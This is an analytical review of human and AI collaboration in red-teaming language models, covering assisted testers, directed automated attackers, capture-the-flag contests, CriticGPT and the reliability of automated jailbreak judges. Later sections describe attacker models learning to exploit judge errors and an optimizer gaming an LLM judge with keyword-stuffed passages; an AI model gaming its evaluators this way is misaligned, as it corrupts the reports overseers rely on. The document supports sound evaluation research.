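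Measuring only the minutes per failure would have missed differences in how clear and serious the failures were. The contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the more robust filters. When the researchers used the same tool, they found clearer and more serious ones, partly because they had different ideas about where to look.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to attack the filter. Its attacks varied little, and many were harmless passages that a filter had wrongly classed as injuries. The researchers dropped the idea without measuring its success rate. Contractors did better with the tool than without it, so if people were stronger attackers than the model, contractors with the tool would also have done better than the model. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to synergy, but it depends on how weak automated attackers were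 in 2022, and GPT-Red's results make it unsafe to assume that people are still stronger.

In AdaTest, another system from 2022, a person and a language model develop tests in a repeating loop. The language model proposes tests similar to those the person already has. The person throws out invalid tests, checks how the target model did on the rest and sorts them into topics, and the language model uses the results to propose more. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) found in experiments on eight tasks that users were five to ten times more effective at finding bugs with AdaTest than with existing approaches. The users included experts and non-experts, and Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* describes the tool as simple enough for people who cannot program. The gain is much larger than the one Ziegler and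 colleagues measured, but the two figures come from different tasks and different kinds of help.

### How suggestions change the tester's work

Suggestions can give testers ideas but also limit the ideas they have. In the shopping-assistant study, 24 students said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own probes were more creative or effective. Six described anchoring, in which the first examples they saw shaped what they wrote afterwards. One of them started to write probes in the AI's style. Another found the suggestions a good starting point when short of ideas but not much use when they already had a clear idea.

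Anchoring does more harm to a team than to a single tester. Copying the model's style may help one tester find more failures, but if all the testers copy it, their findings will overlap more with one another's and with those of any automated attacker built on the same model. Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI at or with an e-commerce company, and one worried that generated probes would converge on the average. The study did not measure whether the students' probes became more alike.

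The detector and the drafted reports had a different effect, because they gave students finished work to approve. The detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 assisted probes. On those, the student recorded the same kind of failure as the detector 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. Of the 160 reports that students submitted with the drafting tool available, 150 were the model's unedited draft. One student reported spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping.

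The students recorded 51 successful attacks, but they would have recorded at least 275 if they had accepted every flag as a real failure. So on at least 224 flagged probes, the student's record named a kind of failure but did not count as a successful attack. The 96% may mostly show that students left a label unchanged when they had no reason to care about it. The result is still a problem for a company, because anyone who later sorted the records by kind of failure would be relying on the detector's labels, which are sometimes wrong.

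Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Vipera*, observed similar habits in people testing an image generator. Their 24 participants, 20 students and four experts, looked for bias and other problems in its pictures. Each person had 15 minutes with each of three versions of a testing tool, out of four in all. The simplest version let people write prompts and choose criteria for a model to check, such as the gender of the doctors in a set of pictures. The other versions added AI suggestions, a map of what the pictures contained, or both:

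| Version | Criteria written by AI | Prompts written by AI | Bookmarks per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 1.2 |
| Map | – | – | 1.2 |
| AI suggestions | 87% | 62% | 0.9 |
| Both | 78% | 51% | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues use bookmarks, the pictures or charts that testers saved as evidence, as a rough count of insights. With AI suggestions, people tried more prompts and more criteria but saved fewer bookmarks, both in total and per prompt. They spent more time exploring and less time recording what they saw. Everyone used the simplest version first, so there was less left to discover in later sessions, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result is a reason not to treat wider exploration as proof of more findings.

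Several participants found that the suggestions became repetitive. Many noticed that the model checking the pictures made mistakes, but only about half of them tried to correct it. Even so, participants felt they performed better with the full tool than with the simplest one, so a red team should not choose its tools by asking testers how well they think they did.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

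The most obvious protection against anchoring is to let testers work on their own ideas first. One expert in the study by Huang and colleagues relied mainly on looking at the pictures, and thought they would have missed what direct inspection revealed if they had started with the AI versions. The online shop could give each tester 15 minutes with its assistant, save what they find, and then switch on the suggestions. The shop would also learn which failures testers found on their own.

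The support for this order is indirect. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did slightly better when they saw the AI's analysis first, and nobody has tested whether extra variety would make up for such a loss in a red team. Park and colleagues' data could offer early evidence, because about half of the students did their unassisted session before they had seen any suggestions. Comparing the variety of their unassisted probes with the other half's would show whether the AI's influence lasted after students stopped using it. With only 11 unassisted successes, comparing success rates would reveal very little.

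Testers can also ask for specific kinds of suggestions when they want them. AdaTest gave people little control over the direction of the search once it had started, so *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a redesign, AdaTest++, in which a tester can type a request such as "Write sentences about friendship". The tool also includes reusable requests based on how six experts worked. One of them, testing a model that labels text as positive or negative, asked for slightly positive sentences after clearly positive and clearly negative ones exposed no failures.

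Industry practitioners used AdaTest++ on two commercial models and found failures in 26 topic areas, some of which earlier audits had rarely reported. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people can work this way but not that they find more failures by doing so. Students in the shopping-assistant study also found suggestions helpful, especially when they were stuck. But two participants in the study by Huang and colleagues found it demanding to guide the AI by choosing keywords and would have preferred it to predict what they wanted.

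Personas are another way to steer suggestions. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) introduced an automated method for rewriting a starting prompt from the point of view of an invented person, such as a professional red teamer or a yoga instructor. A follow-up with the same short title, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), turned the method into a tool for human testers and tried it with 11 industry practitioners. They first worked without help, then spent about 10 minutes with suggestions based on fixed lists of risks and attack styles, then about 30 minutes with the persona tool. This design suits interviews about how people use each kind of help, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of how many failures they find, because the persona tool always came last and had more time. The study also doesn't show whether an invented yoga instructor leads to the failures that a real one would notice.

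Showing testers what they have not yet covered may widen the search without telling them what to write. AdaTest++ displays topics as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests beside each, so testers can see which areas have had little attention. The best evidence comes from the study by Huang and colleagues, in which a map on its own led people to check more criteria while saving as many bookmarks per prompt as before. The map did not noticeably increase the number of prompts, and some people found it tiring or restrictive.

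A shared display could be more useful to a team than a separate one for each tester. When the 71 students worked without AI help, four of the strategies had three or fewer users each. A display of the whole group's work would have shown those gaps while there was still time to fill them. But the display can only cover areas that somebody has listed, so testers also need time to work without it.

Some tools help people notice failures without suggesting attacks. *WeAudit* (2025) reports that ordinary users often spotted harms they had missed when they compared outputs from different prompts side by side or looked back through their earlier results. The online shop's testers could compare the answers two customers with different backgrounds get to the same question. Such tools carry less risk of anchoring, because the tester still writes the prompts.

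The strongest numerical evidence supports trying suggestions on the target before showing them to the tester. Bartolo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing suggestions in six groups of settings. In every group, workers fooled the target more often when they saw questions it had answered badly than when they saw the assistant's most likely questions. The success rate at least doubled in four of the groups and rose by more than two-thirds in the other two. But a tool that has already found working attacks has done most of an automated attacker's job, and the tester mainly checks its results.

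## Having people direct an automated attacker

In directed automation, an automated attacker writes and sends the attacks, while a person can set goals, suggest starting strategies, make corrections along the way and decide when to stop. The choice of goal changes how often attacks succeed, and a correction can get the attacker unstuck when it stalls. But models can now supply many of the strategies and some of the corrections. In the largest set of red-teaming records, users who combined manual work with automation solved fewer challenges than users who only automated. The two groups may have faced different problems, so this doesn't show that the manual work did harm.

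### Goals and instructions

People set an attacker's goal in its instructions. To vary the goal, Feffer and colleagues started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human red teamers. A model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The broad versions named only the kind of harm, the intermediate ones named a subtype, and the specific ones added a particular example. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

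| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions reduced success for two kinds of harm and had a mixed effect on the third. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest target, success fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either of the narrower ones. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm makes a well-guarded model more likely to refuse. A broad goal also leaves the attacker free to pick an easy example, so a higher success rate may come with less serious failures.

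Very short and very long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) did better than medium ones (14.9%). Instructions that defined the harm (15.1%) did worse than those that didn't (18.7%). These differences are less reliable than those in the table because the researchers did not vary length or definitions on purpose. Whether a version defined the harm depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from, so another feature of those texts could explain why versions with definitions did worse.

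Together, the instruction features explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the kind of harm, the source text and the target model raised this to about 10%. Most of the variation was therefore between individual attacks, and careful wording will not turn a weak attacker into a strong one. But rewriting instructions takes little effort, so a red team can try several versions on a small sample before starting a long run.

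The goal matters most because it affects what the search leaves out. If the online shop tells its attacker to look for invented product features, the attacker may never test the returns policy. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot show that a system is free of harms left out of the exercise's instructions.

### Starting strategies

People can also give the attacker a set of methods to begin with. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, tested how much these add. In their system, one model-driven agent reads research papers, turns promising methods into working code and keeps those that pass a trial. Another agent chooses methods for each harmful request and records which ones succeed. The researchers supplied four methods and the system added eight. They then compared the two sets on the model Llama-3.1-70B:

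| Methods available | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Four supplied by the researchers | 75% |
| Eight added by the system | 78% |
| All twelve | 82% |

One sentence in the paper gives the combined result as 86%, but this is probably a mistake, because the table for this experiment, the main results table and the discussion of the main results all give 82%. Adding the researchers' methods to the system's own produced a gain of 4 points if the result was 82%, or 8 points if it was 86%. If the experiment used all 240 requests from the main test, the 95% confidence interval is about −3 to +11 points for the smaller gain and about 1 to 15 for the larger, so the gain is statistically significant only if 86% is correct.

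The researchers' four methods thus added little, and possibly nothing, to the eight the system had found. If the two sets had failed on unrelated requests, at least one would have succeeded on about 95% of them (1 − 0.25 × 0.22). The combined system succeeded on far fewer, which suggests that both sets had trouble with many of the same requests. It also had to choose among twelve methods within its usual budget, so running the two sets separately might have succeeded on more requests.

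The labels "human" and "system" exaggerate the contrast. Several of the eight added methods came from human-written papers, and one of the researchers' four methods uses a model to refine its attacks. Zhou and colleagues show that people no longer have to give the system known methods one by one, but they don't show that it could have worked without human discoveries.

### What the Crucible records show

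*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analyses 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In a typical challenge, the user had to make a model reveal protected information. Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, counted each user's work on each challenge as one pair and checked whether the user eventually solved it:

| How the user attacked the challenge | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
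|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both (hybrid) | 187 | 63.1% |

Hybrid pairs did better than manual ones but about 14 points worse than purely automated ones. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is:

13.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.769 × 0.231 ÷ 160 + 0.631 × 0.369 ÷ 187) ≈ 13.8 ± 9.5

The interval runs from about 4 to 23 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An accurate interval would be somewhat wider, because some users probably appear in several pairs and their results are not independent.

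The gap still doesn't show that human involvement makes automated attacks less successful. A user counted as hybrid on a challenge if they had at least one manual and one automated session on it. Someone who tried by hand, gave up and wrote a script would count as hybrid even if they never intervened again. Someone whose first script worked would have no reason to try anything else and would count as purely automated. People are also more likely to switch methods when they find a challenge hard.

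This kind of selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose automation solves 90% of easy challenges and 50% of hard ones, whether or not the user also works by hand. If two-thirds of the purely automated pairs involve easy challenges, but only one-third of the hybrid pairs do, the solve rates are:

- automation only: 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 50% ≈ 77%
- hybrid: 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 50% ≈ 63%

These made-up figures match the real rates almost exactly, although manual work has no effect in the example. Dreadnode's results for each challenge combine hybrid and purely automated pairs, so readers cannot check how difficulty differed between the two groups.

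Users of automation did not do better by picking easier challenges. Weighting the manual solve rate on each challenge by its number of automated and hybrid pairs gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. Users of automation may still have been more skilled or more determined, and they tried far more often, averaging 472.5 attempts per automated session compared with 8.0 per manual session.

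Errors in labelling could also have affected the gap. Dreadnode defined a session as a series of attempts with no break longer than five minutes. Simple rules settled the clear cases:

- more than 1,000 requests: automated
- more than 40 requests within a minute: automated
- ten requests or fewer: manual

A statistical classifier then used features such as the number of requests and the regularity of their timing to identify sessions that were likely automated. It passed these to two models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, and a session counted as automated if either model flagged it. The final count was 868 of 19,823 sessions, fewer than the 881 that GPT-4o alone had flagged, so the paper's description of the rule must be incomplete.

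Dreadnode acknowledges that this process probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. A single mistake could misclassify a purely manual user as hybrid and pull the hybrid solve rate down towards the manual rate of 47.6%. But if true hybrids did as well as pure automation, nearly half of the hybrid pairs would have to be mislabelled manual ones to explain the full gap between the hybrid and automated rates. The process could also label automated sessions as manual, such as a ten-request test of a script.

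A person also had to set up any script behind a "purely automated" result, so both sides of the comparison involved human direction. Because the records include times, Dreadnode could run a fairer test by comparing users who had failed the same number of times on a challenge and then either only automated or kept switching between manual and automated attempts.

### A contest between assisted people and AI agents

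*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, February 2026) describes a live 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new security puzzles. Each puzzle in such a contest hides a piece of text, the flag, which a team finds to prove it has solved the puzzle. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant built on Claude models. The researchers also gave the puzzles to four autonomous agent systems, each run on three Claude models, for a total of 12 configurations. The puzzles involved ordinary software and data rather than AI systems, so the results apply to AI red teaming only by analogy.

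The best agent solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 or $96 in model fees (the paper gives both figures).

The result for the best of 12 configurations overstates how well the agents typically did. The median configuration solved only three or four puzzles, and the 12 together succeeded in 67 of 204 cases, or 33%. But a company would not choose a configuration at random. The winning system had already done well in a contest for AI agents, and agents using its model, Sonnet 4.5, solved 49% of puzzles on average, compared with 15% for those using the weaker Haiku 3.5.

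The people using the AI often limited its performance. Before the contest, 80% expected to work with it by trial and error, but they most often pasted in a whole puzzle and asked for a solution. People who rated their AI experience as high succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for people with little experience. The experienced users wrote better prompts, and the top scorers also gave the assistant facts about the puzzle that it lacked. Less experienced users often left out this context and then followed a wrong idea for a long time.

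People rarely exercised control over the assistant's suggestions. They rejected fewer than 1% of its commands after reviewing them, and the median time between a suggestion and the user's report of the result was 23 seconds. One of the puzzle authors, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought such users did little more than pass commands and results between the AI and the computer. An agent that runs its own commands doesn't need a person to do this. The study did not assign anyone to work without AI, so it cannot show how much the assistant helped.

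Some puzzles were much harder for people than for agents, and others were the reverse:

| Puzzle | Human teams that solved it | Agent configurations that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 44% | 92% |
| Cryptography, second puzzle | 51% | 75% |
| Web security, second puzzle | 5% | 33% |
| Cryptography, first puzzle | 63% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering, second puzzle | 35% | 25% |
| Reverse engineering, third puzzle | 2% | 0% |

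Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program works without its original code. Tang and colleagues take these differences as a sign that people and AI have complementary strengths, but the agent column combines strong and weak agents. The best agent solved every puzzle that any of the 12 configurations solved, including the first cryptography puzzle. The human teams (about 43, judging by the percentages) collectively solved those 12 puzzles and two more, so pooling everyone's answers would have raised the best agent's total from 12 to 14.

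### Corrections along the way

After the contest, Tang and colleagues asked the best agent's developers to retry the five puzzles it had failed, watching the agent and stepping in when they chose. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points, enough for first place.

One of the two involved a program with a graphical interface. The agent used up its budget trying to run it on a system without a display. A person then told the agent to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest of the work.

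This is a promising demonstration of directed automation, but the researchers report no control run in which the agent retried the same five puzzles with extra time and no help. It had already had up to three attempts at each, so luck is not an obvious explanation. The human help also varied in kind. Supplying the blocked file and choosing a system with a display were setup tasks that someone could have done beforehand, but redirecting the agent to other parts of the code required knowledge of the problem.

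The conversations from the contest provide some evidence that such knowledge helps. On one hardware puzzle, a team that added its own observations got much further than three of the agent systems. The same team did no better than those agents on a coding puzzle, where it gave its assistant only the original text.

Lin and colleagues tested how much direction an agent needs by giving ARTEMIS hints about the four vulnerabilities it had missed. They wrote hints at five levels of detail, and ARTEMIS had one attempt of up to two hours at each vulnerability with each level of hint. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints and two at each of the next two levels. With the two vaguest kinds of hint, it succeeded in only one of eight attempts. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which hints led to one of the vulnerabilities, and there were too few attempts for the exact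 counts to mean much.

These hints came from people who already knew the answer. A red team's director usually doesn't, so the results are closer to an upper limit on how much direction can help. ARTEMIS often reported a minor fault on a machine and moved on when the machine also had a serious one. This suggests that a person who suspected more was wrong could usefully send it back without knowing exactly what it would find.

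Corrections can also come from a model. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, compared ways to divide an automated attacker's work between model sessions. They recommend having the target's own session diagnose why an attack failed and a separate attacker write the next one. A person's routine feedback on failed attempts may therefore add little. People are more likely to help when they have information the models lack, such as which of the shop's policies changed last week.

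### Deciding when to stop

An attacker can waste its budget by continuing too long or miss failures by stopping too soon. In Lin and colleagues' study, people reported vulnerabilities throughout their ten hours, while the coding agent Codex said it was finished in under 20 minutes and another agent, CyAgent, in just under two hours. A person can decide whether to let the agent stop, or a fixed rule can keep it working.

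In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) used a rule of this kind. They gave 12 models 70 Crucible challenges and required each run to continue until it succeeded or reached 100 steps. Most models had ten runs at each challenge. Successful runs averaged 19 messages, compared with 186 for unsuccessful runs. Unsuccessful runs also used almost six times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process.

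A run with no success after 40 or 50 messages may still succeed. Failed runs were long mainly because the rule required them to continue, and an average of 19 can include some late successes. In Dreadnode's records, one automated session solved its challenge on attempt 614.

Restarting the attacker is often better than stopping or letting it continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model Dawson and colleagues tested, succeeded in 46.9% of its runs, so one run at each of the 70 challenges would solve about 33 on average. Over ten runs at each, it solved 43 at least once. Three models each solved one very hard challenge in only one of ten runs. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the attacker can't succeed. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need fewer restarts, but a red team can measure this on its own attacker.

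### When to intervene

The cost of a restart sets a standard for human help. The best contest agent spent about $5.60 per puzzle. Lin and colleagues put the average pay of a US penetration tester at about $60 an hour, enough for roughly ten more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and an hour of a person's time would need to offer a better chance than that. If the agent needs a file that a firewall blocks, however, all ten attempts will probably fail, and a minute of human help is worth more than all of them. A red team can tell these cases apart by running the attacker a few times and looking at where it gets stuck:

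| What the records show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The attacker is still finding new valid failures | Leave it alone |
| Runs fail at different points | Start more runs |
| Runs keep failing at the same point | Have a person read the record and suggest another approach |
| A tool, file or permission is missing | Supply it if real attackers would have it, then restart |
| The attacker reports a minor fault and moves on | Send it back if the area looks promising |
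| "Successes" come from a mistake in the automatic check | Stop the run and correct the check |
| New attacks closely resemble old ones | Give it a different goal or starting strategy |

The last row matters most for attackers trained only to succeed, since their attacks became more alike in Tava's experiments. A person could also step in too early. In the contest, high-scoring teams tended to give the AI whole puzzles at first and smaller parts later, whereas low-scoring teams gave it larger tasks as time went on. Skilled teams may simply have been better at both stages, but the order makes sense because it lets the AI deal with the easy problems before anyone spends time on the hard ones.

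These rules are inferences from a few cases, and a company can test them during its normal work. Whenever a run stalls, the company could choose at random between having a person help and spending the same money on fresh runs. If human help rescued half of the stalled runs and restarts rescued a fifth, about 36 stalled runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should count the time people spend watching the attacker as well as helping it, because somebody has to notice that it is stuck.

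## Dividing the checking of findings between people and models

The way a red team checks its reports can decide which kind of team appears to find more. Suppose the online shop receives 200 reports from an automated attacker, of which 30% are valid, and 60 from human testers, of which 95% are valid. There are no duplicates, and a person needs ten minutes to check each report:

| | Automated attacker | People |
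|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 60 |
| Valid findings | 60 | 57 |
| False reports | 140 | 3 |
| Checking time | 33 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking time per valid finding | 33 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Valid findings confirmed in the first ten hours | 18 | 57 |

The automated attacker finds slightly more failures than the people do, but each of its valid findings takes three times as long to confirm. If the shop has only ten hours to check each team's findings, it can confirm 57 valid ones from the people and 18 from the attacker. This assumes that 30% of the attacker's findings are valid, and some automated searchers do much better. Nine of the 11 findings from the stronger version of ARTEMIS were valid, so confirming each valid one would have taken only a little longer than confirming one of the people's.

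Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding whether a model's finding is worth a person's attention:

net value = P(valid) × cost avoided − cost of checking − P(false) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a check costs the shop $10 and a false alarm wastes another $20 of an engineer's time. A report from the attacker is then worth checking only if a valid finding would save more than $80, because (10 + 0.7 × 20) ÷ 0.3 = 80. For a report from a human tester, the threshold is about $12.

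### CriticGPT: people, a model and both together

The clearest comparison of people, models and the two together at finding flaws comes from code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To create the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug and rated several critiques of the altered code. Training made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

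The test compared critiques by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft. Some of the code contained inserted bugs, and some contained natural mistakes that an earlier contractor had caught. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. Raters saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each one caught the known bug, missed a serious problem or invented a false one.

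| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
| False bugs reported | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to critiques by people alone (natural bugs) | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The paper shows the rates of bugs caught and false bugs only in charts, so the first two rows give rankings instead of figures. The 95% confidence intervals for the preferences, recalculated from the paper's narrower intervals, are about 58% to 67% for CriticGPT and 56% to 65% for the team. These ranges overlap, so raters had no clear preference between the two. On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

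The team of contractors and CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors alone but no more than CriticGPT alone, which is augmentation without synergy. The team showed a kind of synergy when false bugs were counted too. CriticGPT could invent fewer bugs by making fewer claims, but it then missed more real ones. The team balanced the two better than CriticGPT did at any setting McAleese and colleagues tried. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they worked mainly as checkers. Reducing false bugs therefore took human time, which the comparison did not count.

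Better reviewers might have added more. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they were unfamiliar with particular software libraries.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, so it reflects both how well the model chose answers to recheck and how much its critiques helped the second contractor. The critiques may also have misled some contractors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about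 bugs that did not exist.

Stronger models now review code routinely. Trębacz and colleagues describe a reviewer, based on GPT-5 models, that can run code and look through a whole project. Both abilities helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, though a change does not prove that the comment was right, and some valid comments probably led to no change. The researchers did not repeat the three-way comparison. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a paper from November 2026, still cites the 2024 CriticGPT result as evidence that a team reports fewer nonexistent bugs than a model alone.

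### How often automated judges are wrong

Code has the advantage that a checker can often run it. Judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is less clear-cut, and judges make mistakes in both directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority view of three people on 596 replies. Precision is the share of the replies a judge flagged that people also called harmful. Recall is the share of the harmful replies that the judge flagged. Together they determine the attack success rate that each judge would report:

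reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a general model | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general model | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general model | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from Gao's results. The same replies would give a success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three general models are small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model would probably do much better. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but moves Phi's 36% further from it, to 29%. To correct for missed harm as well, a team would also divide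 by recall, which it can estimate only if people also read replies that the judge did not flag.

A judge's accuracy on one set of replies may not carry over to another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested it on attacks against other models, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would score 50%. On replies to undisguised requests, its accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Three other judges also averaged close to chance.

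This test was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every reply, which removed the obvious refusals. But a second judge in a red team's filter would face the same kind of material. People found harm in only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies, or 22%. (The paper's text says 78%, apparently because it swaps two percentages.)

Judges also disagree about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and ran evaluators from them on the same replies. Some evaluators counted anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, while others required content that could plausibly hurt someone. The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer.

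When judge models assess AI agents, they more often err by being too lenient. In a test reported by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, two judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time over whether an agent had behaved safely. In most of the languages tested, the judges missed nuances and inconsistencies that people noticed. The annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, so people working without those verdicts might have disagreed with the judges more often.

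### How much people agree with each other

Human verdicts are also imperfect. The labellers for Schwinn and colleagues used a five-level scale with a written definition of each level, and a review of 90 of their labels found 95% agreement on which replies were harmful. People agree far less when the standard is open to interpretation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, because they differed on what an AI should do in such conversations.

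Other studies found similar problems when people rated severe or technical harm. The 17 red teamers in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) often disagreed about the most harmful replies from one of the models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that ratings of equally dangerous requests could differ by 100 points when only the wording changed. It also warns that raters may not know enough to judge material on subjects such as nuclear reactors. Yet the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had no common standard for choosing annotators, and some used crowdworkers while others used students or colleagues.

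Asking a narrower question can help checkers agree. In the CriticGPT study, raters agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught a described bug than about which critique was better overall. The shop could therefore ask its checkers whether the assistant said the product has a feature that the listing doesn't mention, rather than whether the reply was harmful.

### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

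An attacker model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to produce the judge's false alarms. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a training loop that makes an attack more likely when the judge scores it above the average for its goal. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a failure, training reinforces that attack as if it had worked.

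Suppose that before training, 10 of every 100 attacks cause a real failure and 5 only fool the judge. After training, 20 cause a real failure and 60 only fool the judge. The measured success rate rises from 15% to 80%, but the share of reported successes that are real failures falls from 67% to 25%.

An attacker can benefit from the same errors without any training by trying often enough. If a judge wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000, an attacker that makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Schwinn and colleagues studied an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest judged success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. They also found that people did not rate replies as consistently more harmful as attacks went through more rounds of improvement.

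*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from outside red teaming. A program was improving another model's instructions using scores from an LLM judge. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, and the program's instructions came to have the model open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The scores rose although the passage added nothing. The researchers had tuned the judge on a small set of cases. It matched human labels 80% of the time on that set, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

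Using a separate judge for the final count is a sensible precaution. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker for long conversations and evaluates it with both a separate judge and people. But a second model may make the same errors as the first. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. People should therefore check a random sample of the attacker's "successes" at intervals during training. If the measured success rate rises while the share that people confirm falls, the attacker is probably learning to fool the judge.

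### Ways to divide the work

The table applies four arrangements to the attacker's 200 reports. It assumes that a model filter passes 90% of the valid reports and 20% of the false ones, and that a specialist needs half an hour to settle a dispute:

| Arrangement | Human time | Result | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | 33 hours | 60 valid findings | A growing backlog, or checkers who approve planted false reports |
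| A model filters, then a person confirms what it passes and checks 30 of its rejects | 19 hours | About 55 valid findings | Valid findings among the rejects |
| A model decides, and a person checks 50 random reports | 8 hours | An estimate of 38 to 82 valid findings, with most reports unchecked | The person overturns more verdicts than in earlier samples |
| A person and a model judge separately, and a specialist settles disputes | 58 hours | Up to 60 valid findings, with a second opinion on each | Disputes become rare, but accuracy on planted reports does not improve |

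Filtering saves 14 hours, but it loses enough valid findings to leave the attacker slightly behind the human testers, who have 57. The filter rejects 118 reports, six of them valid. If someone checks 30 of the rejects, there is about a 16% chance that none of the six will be among them. One sample with no valid reports is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, and the shop should combine samples from several weeks.

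Trębacz and colleagues set their reviewer to avoid false alarms, even though it then missed more bugs, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They make the opposite choice for checks used in training, where catching more mistakes matters more. This difference is another reason for a red team not to filter reports with the judge that trained its attacker. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee, a risk that a low rate of false alarms would hide.

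Sampling suits a team that wants to measure an attack success rate, since the team doesn't need to know which individual reports are valid. A team that has to give engineers a list of faults to fix does need to know, so sampling doesn't suit it.

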